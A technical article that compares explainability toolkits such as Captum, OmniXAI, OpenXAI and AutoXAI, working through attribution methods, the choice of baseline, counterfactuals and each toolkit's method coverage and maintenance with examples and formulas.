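# Open-source explainability toolkits compared: Captum, OmniXAI, OpenXAI, AutoXAI and automated explanation pipelines

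## What an explainability toolkit does

An explainability toolkit is a software library that helps people work out why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Neural networks and other large models compute each output through a very long chain of arithmetic, and a person can learn almost nothing about the reasons for a result by reading that chain step by step. Researchers have proposed many methods for producing more useful explanations, and a toolkit puts several of them behind a common programming interface so that users can switch between them without rewriting much code.

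Most of the methods produce post hoc explanations, which means they explain a model that has already been trained and leave it unchanged. The alternative is to train a model simple enough to understand directly, such as a short decision tree. Post hoc explanations can expose faults that accuracy figures hide. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. Explaining one prediction revealed that it rested on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

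### One prediction to explain

Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Choose You?*, describe a typical user. Alice is a data scientist in a medical laboratory. Her colleague Bob, a physician, uses a neural network that takes ten measurements from a patient and predicts how far the patient's diabetes will progress. For some rare cases Bob wants to know how each measurement influenced the prediction. Alice has the model and the data, and she has to make several decisions before she can give Bob an answer:

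- She needs a method that works with her kind of data and her kind of model, and whose output answers Bob's question in a form he can use.
- She has to pick the layer to explain. Bob cares about the measurements that go in, but a developer debugging the network might care more about the neurons in a hidden layer.
- Many methods compare the patient with a baseline, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". For images people often use an all-black picture. For a blood test there is no obvious equivalent.
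- The method will have other settings, such as how many altered copies of the patient's record to try or how many measurements to show Bob. These are explanation hyperparameters: they belong to the explanation method and not to the model.
- Finally, she has to check the result. Bob's decisions are high-stakes, so the explanation should be faithful to what the model actually computes. Blood measurements are noisy, so it should also be stable, changing little when the input changes slightly. And it should be short, because Bob is busy.

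Bob wants an attribution, which is a list of numbers, one per input feature, that measure how much each feature contributed to the output. For his patient, the list has ten numbers, usually positive for measurements that pushed the prediction up and negative for those that pushed it down. For an image, it has one number per pixel or patch, and software usually draws these as a heatmap. Attribution can also cover only part of a network. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes attributing the output to the inputs, the output to the neurons of a hidden layer, and one hidden neuron's activity to the inputs.

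The kind of data Alice's model takes in, called its modality, and her level of access to the model narrow her choice of method. The modality can be tables, images, text, time series or a mixture. A model-agnostic method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model that returns predictions, including one on someone else's server. A model-specific method needs access to the model's internals, such as its gradients or layers.

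Model-agnostic methods usually take more computing time because they rerun the model for every altered input. Kokhlikyan and colleagues timed two methods on one image, using one graphics processor. Feature ablation, which blanks out features and reruns the model, took 140 seconds, while integrated gradients, a gradient method explained below, took 42 seconds. They ran integrated gradients with 2,990 steps, around ten times the usual maximum, so the gap is probably much wider in ordinary use.

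### Five ways to compute an attribution

In the formulas below, $f$ is the model's output (for a classifier, its score for one class), $x$ is the input and $a_i$ is the attribution to feature $i$. Three of the methods use gradients and two use only the model's inputs and outputs.

The plain gradient is the simplest. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used

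$$a_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

which measures how fast the output changes when feature $i$ moves a tiny amount. Their reasoning was that any smooth model looks roughly linear close to a given input, and the gradient supplies the weights of that linear approximation. It takes a single backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses. But a rate of change is not a contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is 1.05 for $x_1$ and 10 for $x_2$, whatever the amounts. If someone puts 1,000 into the first investment and 10 into the second, the first yields 1,050 of the final capital and the second only 100. The absolute value also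 throws away the sign, so evidence for a class and evidence against it look the same.

Gradient times input corrects for the size of the feature:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if feature $i$ went to zero. On the investment model it gives exactly 1,050 and 100, but it is inaccurate when the model is curved or flat near the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=2$, but the function is already flat at $x=2$, so the gradient there is zero and both gradient methods give the only input an attribution of zero.

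Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as the remedy, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

On the flat function the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1. The attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Software replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the total and adding points if it is off. They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type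 with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness again from four different sets of assumptions. These results all take the baseline as given, so they don't help Alice choose one.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no gradients. It describes the input as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as words in a text or patches of an image. It then generates many altered copies with some parts missing, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model $g$ (normally a linear one) to the results:

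$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

$z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is its list of ones and zeros for present and absent parts, and $D$ is a distance, so copies closer to the original get more weight. The penalty $\Omega$ keeps the explanation short, for example by allowing at most ten non-zero weights. The weights of $g$ are the attribution. With 5,000 copies, LIME explained a prediction from a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction from the Inception image network took about ten minutes. The user has to choose the parts, the distance, the kernel width $\sigma$ and the number of copies. The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no combination of present and absent patches will reveal that it relies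 on the sepia tone.

KernelSHAP keeps LIME's regression but takes its weights from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Let $F$ be the set of $M$ features and $v(S)$ the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. Then

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

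In words: add the features one at a time, note how much the output moves when feature $i$ arrives, and average over every possible order. Computing this exactly takes $2^M$ values of $v$. That is 1,024 for Bob's ten measurements and hopeless for an image. Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear regression gives the same answer if a copy with $k$ features present gets the weight

$$\pi(k) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

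and the penalty term is zero. The weight is infinite for $k=0$ and $k=M$, which forces the attributions to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output. KernelSHAP fits this regression on a sample of the copies, and it often needs many of them for an accurate estimate, as *FastSHAP* (2021), a paper on a faster alternative, notes. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats KernelSHAP as one member of a broad family of methods that fit a simple model to altered copies of an input. What separates the members is the kind of simple model, the way they alter the input and the way they measure error.

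Most models cannot accept a missing value, so KernelSHAP has to fill the gaps, typically with values from other records or their averages. These values serve as the baseline. The usual shortcut also assumes that the features are independent, so with correlated measurements it can produce combinations of values that no real patient could have. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that inputs so unlike the training data would distort the attributions.

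### How the baseline changes the answer

A small example shows how much these settings matter. The model $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 x_2$ outputs 6 for the input $(2,3)$.

With the baseline $(0,0)$, the straight line to the input consists of the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2 = 3\alpha$, which averages 1.5, and multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 3. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1 = 2\alpha$, which averages 1, and multiplying this by the distance of 3 also gives 3. Integrated gradients therefore assigns equal credit of 3 to each input.

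With the baseline $(2,0)$, the line consists of the points $(2, 3\alpha)$. The first feature is constant along this line, so its attribution is 0. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ is 2 everywhere on the line, and multiplying by the change in $x_2$, which is 3, gives 6. The attribution is therefore $(0,6)$.

The same calculation for all five methods looks like this, with the baseline value standing in for an absent feature in LIME and KernelSHAP:

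| Method | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Gradient times input | (6, 6) | (6, 6) |
| Integrated gradients | (3, 3) | (0, 6) |
| LIME | from (2, 2) to (3, 3), depending on kernel width | (0, 6) |
| KernelSHAP | (3, 3) | (0, 6) |

The LIME row uses a linear model with no constant term and no penalty, fitted to one copy of each of the four combinations of present and absent features, with equal weight on the two combinations that lack one feature. The plain gradient and gradient times input do not change because they have no baseline setting. Gradient times input assigns a total credit of 12 for an output of 6 because removing either feature alone would reduce the product to zero.

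Both $(3,3)$ and $(0,6)$ are valid because they explain the output of 6 relative to different cases where the output would be 0. The first uses a case where both features are zero, and the second uses one where $x_1$ is already 2. In Bob's clinic, the corresponding choice might be whether to compare a patient with an average patient or with their own record from last year.

The standard checks do not show which baseline to choose either. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline where the model's output is close to zero, and both baselines give exactly zero. Both attributions add up to 6, as completeness requires. They also advise that a baseline should contain no signal, which favours $(0,0)$ if zero means the absence of signal, as it does for a black image but not for blood pressure. Kokhlikyan and colleagues leave the decision to the user, writing that the baseline "needs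 to be carefully chosen".

Changing the method can affect the attributions as much as changing the baseline. Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on the product above, but they differ on $f = \min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues report this case and call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

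### Who built the toolkits

Facebook AI released Captum for models written in PyTorch, a deep-learning framework, because existing explanation libraries supported PyTorch poorly. Its developers wanted one library that would work with many kinds of data, in research and in production.

Salesforce designed OmniXAI to give practitioners a single library for several data types, several machine-learning frameworks and every stage of a project, from exploring the data to explaining a deployed model's decisions (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2022).

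OpenXAI comes from a team based mainly at Harvard and is instead meant for comparing explanation methods with one another. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) packages datasets, trained models, explanation methods and scoring measures together so that anyone can rerun the comparison.

Cugny and colleagues, at the Toulouse universities and the company SolutionData Group, built AutoXAI to automate the decisions that Alice faces. It recommends a method and tunes the method's hyperparameters to the user's stated priorities.

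PnPXAI (for "plug and play") comes from the South Korean university KAIST. Kim, Kim and colleagues (*PnPXAI*, 2025) wrote it to automatically inspect a neural network, then select and tune the methods that can run on it, so that non-experts can get an explanation.

OpenXAI, the Harvard benchmark, is unrelated to OpenXAIProject, the GitHub organisation that hosts PnPXAI's code. OpenXAIProject grew out of South Korea's explainable-AI research programme. In the keynote slides *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Jaesik Choi, one of PnPXAI's developers, lists it among the results of the programme's first phase, which ran from July 2017 to December 2021. The Harvard team published its benchmark after that phase ended.

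## The data types and explanation methods each toolkit supports

Most of the differences in what the four toolkits support come from how each one handles models and data. Captum treats a model as a function that takes arrays of numbers and returns numbers. OmniXAI treats it as the last step of a pipeline that begins with raw data, such as a table with named columns. OpenXAI comes with its own tables and trained models, while AutoXAI works on the user's tables with methods that need only the model's predictions.

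### Captum: any function of tensors

PyTorch stores data in tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. One of Alice's patient records is a row of ten numbers, and a colour image is a block of height × width × 3 numbers. To get an attribution, Alice passes Captum a forward function (the code that turns inputs into outputs), an input tensor and, if the model has several outputs, the index of the one she wants to explain. Captum returns a tensor of the same shape as the input, with one attribution for each number. The procedure is the same whether the numbers are blood measurements, pixels or audio samples.

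Captum's feature ablation code accepts "the forward function of the model or any modification of it", so Alice could write a function that returns the difference between two of her model's outputs and find out which measurements drive that difference. The function doesn't have to contain a neural network if she uses a method that only reruns the model. The *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* in Captum's documentation lists feature ablation, occlusion and Shapley value sampling as suitable for any traditional or neural network model. A random forest would work if Alice wrapped it in a function that converts tensors into the format the forest expects. The gradient methods need a function that PyTorch can differentiate.

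Captum's code makes a few fixed assumptions. The first dimension of every tensor must index the examples, so each patient has a row. If the user gives no baseline, feature ablation uses zero, regardless of how the data was prepared. Whether zero is sensible depends on that preparation. It represents an average patient if Alice standardised her measurements by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread, but a patient with no blood pressure if she left them raw.

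By default, feature ablation treats every number as a separate feature, so a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 features and needs as many altered copies. Users can group numbers by supplying a feature mask, a tensor of integers in which all positions with the same integer form one feature. Grouping the image into 16 × 16 pixel squares across all three colours leaves 196 features. In tables, data scientists often split one categorical column into several columns of zeros and ones. A mask can group these columns so that ablation replaces them together, which avoids giving the model a record with no category if the replacement values encode a valid one.

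Which method needs the least computation therefore depends on the number of features. Integrated gradients needs one forward and backward pass per step, however many features there are, while ablation needs one forward pass per feature. For Alice's ten measurements, ablation runs the model on ten altered copies, and integrated gradients with 50 steps runs it on 50. For the image without a mask, ablation needs about 3,000 times as many passes as integrated gradients.

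### Looking inside the network

As well as input attributions, Captum can compute layer and neuron attributions. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* lists layer and neuron versions of many of the same methods, including integrated gradients and feature ablation. It also lists conductance, which measures how much of an integrated-gradients attribution flows through a particular hidden neuron $h$:

$$\text{Cond}_i^{h}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

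The derivatives are taken along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input. Summing a neuron's conductance over all the inputs gives the neuron's total contribution to the output.

A toy network on the package page of Captum shows why this can matter. It has three inputs, three hidden neurons and fixed weights. For the inputs in the example, which lie between 0 and 1, one hidden neuron always stays at zero, and the first output simplifies to

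$$f(x) = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_1) - (2x_1 + 3x_2 + 4x_3)$$

The second example input is roughly $(0.689, 0.074, 0.867)$. With a baseline of zeros, the exact attributions are:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the second hidden neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_1)$ | 1.377 | 0 | −1.733 | −0.356 |
| Through the third hidden neuron | −1.377 | −0.222 | −3.466 | −5.065 |
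| Integrated gradients on the inputs | 0 | −0.222 | −5.199 | −5.421 |

In the bottom row, $x_1$ pushes the output up through one neuron and down through another by the same amount, so someone who looked only at that row would conclude that the model ignores $x_1$. These effects don't cancel for the other example input, where $x_1$ is larger than $x_3$ and the second neuron switches off, and $x_1$ gets an attribution of −0.592. This would matter to a developer debugging the network, but probably not to Bob.

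Captum prints conductances of 1.336 and −1.681 for the second neuron, about 3% short of the exact values, because it replaces the integral with a sum. Several methods can report a "convergence delta", which is how far their attributions fall short of completeness.

### Mixed inputs and large jobs

Some models take more than one kind of data. A visual question answering model, for example, takes a picture and a question about it. For such models, Captum accepts a tuple of tensors and returns an attribution tensor for each. Kokhlikyan and colleagues asked a visual question answering model "what is on the picture", and it predicted "elephant" with a probability of 0.55. They totalled the attributions for each modality to see whether the picture or the question influenced the answer more.

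Integrated gradients has the completeness property, so the totals of its signed attributions divide the credit between the picture and the question. Totals of absolute values don't have this property, and small noisy attributions across 150,000 pixel values could outweigh those of five words. Both kinds of total depend on the separate baselines used for the picture and the question.

Gradient methods also need an extra step for text. A language model receives each word or word fragment as an integer label, and gradients require inputs that can change by tiny amounts. Users therefore compute attributions at the embedding layer, which turns each integer into a list of real numbers, and then add up the attributions for each word.

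Integrated gradients can run out of memory because it makes a copy of the input for every step. With the 2,990 steps in the timing test, the copies of one image for the VGG19 image classifier alone take up 1.8 gigabytes. Captum splits the copies into chunks, processes them in turn and combines the results, so memory no longer limits the number of steps. When inputs are small, running feature ablation one altered copy at a time leaves most of the processor idle, so Captum can put several copies into one pass. It checks that the number of outputs grows with the number of copies, because a function that averages over the whole batch would mix up the effects of different features.

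Captum can also spread the work over several graphics processors. The times below are for VGG19 and one image:

| Graphics processors | Integrated gradients | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.62 s | 140.4 s |
| 4 | 26.41 s | 38.39 s |
| 8 | 15.06 s | 22.02 s |

Eight processors made ablation 6.4 times as fast and integrated gradients only 2.8 times as fast. These ratios come from one image on one machine, so they won't carry over exactly to other setups. But ablation is easy to split across processors, and enough hardware removes much of its disadvantage in running time without reducing the total computation.

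### Concepts and training examples

Attributions to pixels can be hard to interpret. If a heatmap covers a zebra's flank, the model might be using the stripes, the colour or the outline. Captum includes TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which can help tell these apart. The user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and some random pictures. TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one hidden layer, which gives a direction in that layer for "more stripes". It then counts how often a small step in this direction raises the zebra score across many zebra pictures.

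Captum's tutorials use TCAV to test for stripes in an image classifier and for positive adjectives in a movie-review classifier. The result describes a whole class of predictions in terms that a person chose. The main weakness of this approach is that TCAV won't reveal that a model relies on something, such as grass in the background, if nobody thinks to test for it.

Other methods trace a prediction back to training examples. The simplest one in Captum's *Influential Examples*, the documentation for these methods, compares the activations of one layer and returns the most similar training examples. Similarity doesn't establish that training on those examples affected the prediction. TracInCP estimates the effect itself. In its basic form, the influence of training example $z$ on test example $z'$ is

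$$I(z, z') = \sum_{c} \eta_c\, \nabla L_c(z) \cdot \nabla L_c(z')$$

The sum runs over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. $\eta_c$ is the learning rate at checkpoint $c$, and $\nabla L_c$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step on $z$ also reduced the error on $z'$. A negative score means learning from $z$ made the prediction for $z'$ worse.

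One of Captum's tutorials also searches for labelling errors by measuring each example's influence on itself. A mislabelled picture tends to have a high score because the model can learn its label only by memorising it.

TracInCP requires much more than an attribution method does. The user needs the training data, the loss function and the saved checkpoints, and the software has to go through the training data once for each checkpoint. A faster way of computing the gradients works only for linear and two-dimensional convolutional layers.

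Version 0.8 added influence functions, which need a single checkpoint. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, a copy of the project's release notes, they estimate how the loss on a test example would change if a training example counted slightly less and the developer retrained the model fully. The score is

$$\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z')$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. For a model with a million parameters, $H$ has a trillion entries. Captum offers two ways to deal with it. `NaiveInfluenceFunction` builds the matrix in full and is practical only for small models, where it can serve as a reference. `ArnoldiInfluenceFunction` never builds it. It multiplies $H$ by a series of vectors, finds a space of perhaps 200 dimensions that contains the most important directions, and keeps about 50 of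 them. After that, each example has a list of about 50 numbers, and the influence of one example on another is just the dot product of their lists. Both versions use this low-rank approximation, and influence scores are themselves only an approximation to removing an example and retraining.

The same release let four methods that rerun the model, including feature ablation, work asynchronously, so a program can do other things while it waits for the model. It also extended support for language models, which a later section covers. Version 0.9.0 requires Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 or later, and it drops Captum Insights, the interactive viewer that Kokhlikyan and colleagues used for the elephant example. A proposed update to PyTorch's Captum tutorial, *Update Captum tutorial dependencies for Captum 0.8.0* on GitHub, stays on the older version because the tutorial relies on the viewer.

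### OmniXAI: explanations in terms of the raw data

OmniXAI has separate data classes for tables, images, text and time series. Users can create instances of these classes from common Python formats, such as a pandas DataFrame or a string. They also supply a preprocessing function that converts the data into the model's numerical inputs.

This arrangement lets the explanation refer to the original features. Suppose a model predicts income from a census record that includes marital status. LIME can change the raw record from "married" to "single", run the preprocessing function and then run the model, so marital status gets one attribution. A toolkit that receives only the converted numbers produces one attribution per converted column unless the user groups the columns. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a German credit dataset in OpenXAI goes from 20 features to 60 after conversion.

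The preprocessing function has to match the one used in training. If Alice standardises her records with averages from the test data, the model will receive slightly different numbers from those it gets in the clinic. She will then be explaining predictions that Bob never sees, and the output may not show the error.

OmniXAI produces explanations through four classes: `TabularExplainer`, `VisionExplainer`, `NLPExplainer` (for text) and `TimeseriesExplainer`. Yang and colleagues describe them as factories, meaning each creates and runs the explanation methods for its data type. The user supplies the model, the preprocessing function and a list of method names. An optional postprocessing function can convert the model's raw outputs into probabilities.

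All four inherit from a class called `AutoExplainerBase`, which looks up each method the user has named, checks whether it is model-agnostic or model-specific and whether it explains one prediction or the whole model, and calls it in the right way. Despite its name, the class doesn't choose or tune methods, so Alice still has to make most of the decisions from the previous section. In the image example in Salesforce's *omnixai.explainers.vision package*, the user asks for LIME, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM (a method that builds a heatmap from a convolutional layer), and also has to tell Grad-CAM which layer to use.

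The methods themselves cover more types of explanation than Captum's attributions do:

- Partial dependence plots set one feature to a series of values in every record and average the model's predictions at each value. Bob could use one to see how the predicted progression of diabetes changes with body mass index across all his patients.
- Accumulated local effects plots and Morris sensitivity analysis also describe how features affect the model in general.
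- The contrastive explanation method looks for two things in an image: a small part that is enough for the predicted class, and features whose absence is necessary for it.
- L2X ("learning to explain") trains a second model to pick out the most informative features of each input.

Salesforce's *omnixai.explainers.tabular.agnostic package*, the current documentation for model-agnostic methods on tables, adds permutation importance, a bias analyser and an explainer that uses ChatGPT.

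OmniXAI accepts scikit-learn models, PyTorch and TensorFlow networks, and any other function that returns predictions. Not every method works with all of them, and a method's requirements can depend on the data type. SHAP accepts any model for tables, but it needs a PyTorch or TensorFlow model for images and a transformer for text. Integrated gradients needs a neural network, and according to Salesforce's *omnixai.explainers.tabular.specific package*, the version for tables supports only continuous features. Users would have to drop columns like marital status to apply it to the census example. The function uses 50 steps by default and returns only the attributions, so users have to check completeness themselves.

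Yang and colleagues demonstrated the methods for tabular data on a census dataset with 14 features. They trained XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one person, LIME and SHAP both attributed the low prediction mainly to an 18-hour working week and no capital gains. Matching explanations offer some reassurance, but both methods work by altering the record and rerunning the model, so they could be wrong in the same way.

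OmniXAI can also find correlated features or classes with too few examples before there is a model to explain. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) argues that most explanation methods cover only the model's output and neglect the data, the setup of the analysis and the quality of the model. By that standard, OmniXAI covers more of the workflow than the other three toolkits, although Captum's influence methods do give some information about the training data.

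### Counterfactuals and MACE

An attribution tells a rejected loan applicant which features counted against them. It doesn't tell them what would have led to a different decision. A counterfactual explanation does, by giving an altered input that is as close as possible to the original and gets a different prediction. For images, and for tables with only continuous features, OmniXAI solves

$$\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\mathcal{H}\Big(f_y(x') - \max_{y'\neq y} f_{y'}(x')\Big) + \|x' - x\|_1$$

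where $y$ is the original prediction, $f_y$ is its probability and $x'$ is now the altered input. The first term penalises $x'$ for as long as the original class is still ahead, and $\lambda$ controls how heavily. The second term adds up the sizes of the changes, which favours changing a few features and leaving the rest alone.

The model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ from the previous section shows how a counterfactual differs from attribution. It outputs 6 for $(2,3)$. Suppose the decision would change if the output fell to 4. This requires reducing $x_1$ by 0.67, to 1.33, or reducing $x_2$ by 1, to 2. Reducing both features takes a larger total change than reducing $x_1$ alone, so the counterfactual is $(1.33, 3)$. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gave the two features equal credit, but the counterfactual changes only one of them. A counterfactual needs no baseline, but it depends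 on the units chosen for each feature. If $x_1$ is measured in units a tenth of the size, the same change to $x_1$ is numerically ten times as large, and the smallest change is then to $x_2$.

This optimisation doesn't suit the census model, because a decision-tree model's output stays flat and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and because marital status can't change by a small amount. For such cases OmniXAI has MACE (model-agnostic counterfactual explanation), which needs only the model's predictions and handles both continuous and categorical features. MACE uses reinforcement learning to search for promising combinations of feature values, then moves the results closer to the original record with a gradient-free descent method. MACE also works on time series, for forecasting and anomaly detection.

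Users can stop MACE from changing certain features. In the census example, Yang and colleagues excluded sex, race, relationship and capital losses. Without exclusions like these, the closest counterfactual might be that the model would predict a high income if the person were a man. That could help someone audit the model for discrimination, but it's useless as advice. Even with exclusions, a counterfactual describes only the model, so working 40 hours a week might change the prediction without raising the person's actual income as much as they hoped.

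For text, OmniXAI uses a language model called Polyjuice to write variations of the input, then sorts them by whether they change the prediction and how close they are to the original.

### OpenXAI and AutoXAI: tables only

OpenXAI contains six attribution methods: LIME, SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over several noisy copies of the input. It also includes a baseline that assigns random scores, which any real method ought to beat. The implementations partly build on Captum, so getting the same answer from both toolkits shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

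OpenXAI includes one synthetic dataset and seven real ones on subjects such as credit, criminal justice and heart disease. The datasets range from 768 to 102,209 records. Each comes with a trained neural network and a trained logistic regression, for 16 models in total. Users can add their own datasets and methods. Still, two types of model are a narrow base for general conclusions about explanation methods. Gradient-boosted trees such as XGBoost, which are very common for this kind of tabular data, are missing, and the four gradient methods couldn't explain them if they were added.

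AutoXAI has LIME and KernelSHAP for attributions, and three methods that choose prototypes, a small set of real records that together represent the dataset. Prototypes wouldn't show Bob how each measurement influenced a prediction, but they could show him what sorts of patient the data contains. All its methods are model-agnostic, so AutoXAI can explain the tree models that OpenXAI leaves out.

### Coverage compared

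In the table below, "any" means any tensor input that suits the method, and a dash means the toolkit's published lists contain no such method. The OmniXAI column draws on the toolkit's current documentation and the fuller list by Yang and colleagues.

| Method | Captum | OmniXAI | OpenXAI | AutoXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | any | tables, images, text | tables | tables |
| Shapley-value methods | any | tables, images, text, time series | tables | tables |
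| Plain gradient, gradient times input | any | – | tables | – |
| Integrated gradients | any | tables (continuous features), images, text | tables | – |
| Feature ablation, occlusion | any | – | – | – |
| Permutation importance | any | tables | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | any, with a convolutional layer | images | – | – |
| Conductance | any | – | – | – |
| Partial dependence, accumulated local effects | – | tables | – | – |
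| Counterfactuals | any, through tools for finding minimal changes | tables, images, text, time series | – | – |
| Concept tests (TCAV) | any | – | – | – |
| Influence of training examples | any | – | – | – |
| Prototypes | – | – | – | tables |

The "any" in Captum's column slightly overstates its support, because users have to convert their data into tensors and turn the results back into something readable. OmniXAI does much of this work itself, but each method needs a separate version for each data type. It lists only two methods for time series, SHAP and MACE.

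Yang and colleagues published a comparison of OmniXAI with five other libraries, including Captum. Every row is a method that OmniXAI supports, so OmniXAI was bound to come out on top. The comparison omits feature ablation, occlusion and conductance, which Captum had offered since 2020. It is a reasonable guide to which of OmniXAI's methods the other libraries have, but it doesn't show which of their methods OmniXAI lacks. A Salesforce promotional page wrongly describes Captum as limited to images and text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues had already used Captum to explain house-price predictions from tabular data, and its current tutorials include two more tabular datasets, one of house prices and one of Titanic passengers.

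Kim and colleagues compare PnPXAI with all four toolkits, and their entries for data types mostly agree with the table above. They credit Captum and OmniXAI with all four data types, and OpenXAI and AutoXAI with tabular data only. They also give OpenXAI a partial mark for model-specific methods because it has gradient methods but none that need operations on particular layers, which seems fair. Their format doesn't show how many methods a toolkit has for each data type, so OmniXAI gets the same tick for its two time series methods as for its many tabular ones.

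The choice of columns favours PnPXAI. Five cover features that correspond to PnPXAI's own components, such as automatic detection of the model's architecture. None cover counterfactuals, concepts or the influence of training examples, which are missing from PnPXAI's list of methods. The list is also inconsistent on tabular data. It recommends only LIME and KernelSHAP, but Kim and colleagues also used integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network, to explain a model of kidney injury based on 79 features from patient records.

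Captum's documentation also has errors, which make the toolkit look less capable than it is. Meta AI (2021) announced that Captum 0.4 included layer-wise relevance propagation, and a current tutorial uses it, but it is missing from both reference lists. The comparison matrix also leaves out LIME and KernelSHAP, and restricts layer conductance to models with a convolutional layer, although the toy network above has none. Alice would do better to check the code or tutorials before concluding that Captum can't do something.

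### Maintenance in 2026

Captum is the safest of the four toolkits to depend on. Anaconda, a distributor of Python software, was offering version 0.9.0 by 20 May 2026. However, Captum's active development also breaks old code, as it did for users of Captum Insights.

It is less clear whether OmniXAI is still maintained. OpenTrain, which tracks the code behind research papers, labelled the project active after recording a change on 2 June 2026, but a single change is weak evidence for that label. Beam (2026), another tracking site, recorded a change on the same day to TransmogrifAI, an unrelated Salesforce project, so both changes may have been routine maintenance across the company's repositories. OmniXAI depends on scikit-learn, PyTorch and TensorFlow, which change often, and without regular updates it could stop working with their new versions.

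Agarwal and colleagues promised in 2022 to update OpenXAI regularly, but that is weak evidence that it is still maintained in 2026. A frozen version has some advantages for benchmarking, because results stay comparable over time. Alice would have more reason to worry about whether AutoXAI is maintained, because she might want to use it on new patients for years. Before relying on either toolkit, she should look at the recent changes to its code and try installing it alongside the versions of Python and scikit-learn her laboratory uses.

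## Why some methods work only on certain layers

Even if a toolkit contains the method Alice wants, it may fail to run on her network or return wrong numbers without a warning. This is rarely a problem for feature ablation, LIME and KernelSHAP, which need only predictions. Grad-CAM, by contrast, needs a layer whose output keeps the picture's spatial layout. DeepLIFT replaces the gradient at every nonlinear step, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs a rule for every kind of operation in the network.

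### Modules, functions and hooks

PyTorch developers can write a ReLU activation in two ways that produce identical predictions. `nn.ReLU()` creates a module, an object that PyTorch registers as part of the model, while `F.relu(x)` calls a function without creating a module.

Much explanation software relies on hooks. A hook is code that a toolkit attaches to one module. PyTorch runs it whenever data passes forward through the module or gradients pass back, and it can read those values or replace them. If a model performs an operation through a function call instead of a module, the toolkit has nothing to attach a hook to. Models compiled with PyTorch's JIT compiler don't support hooks, so layer attribution, neuron attribution and DeepLIFT don't work on them, according to Captum's *FAQ*.

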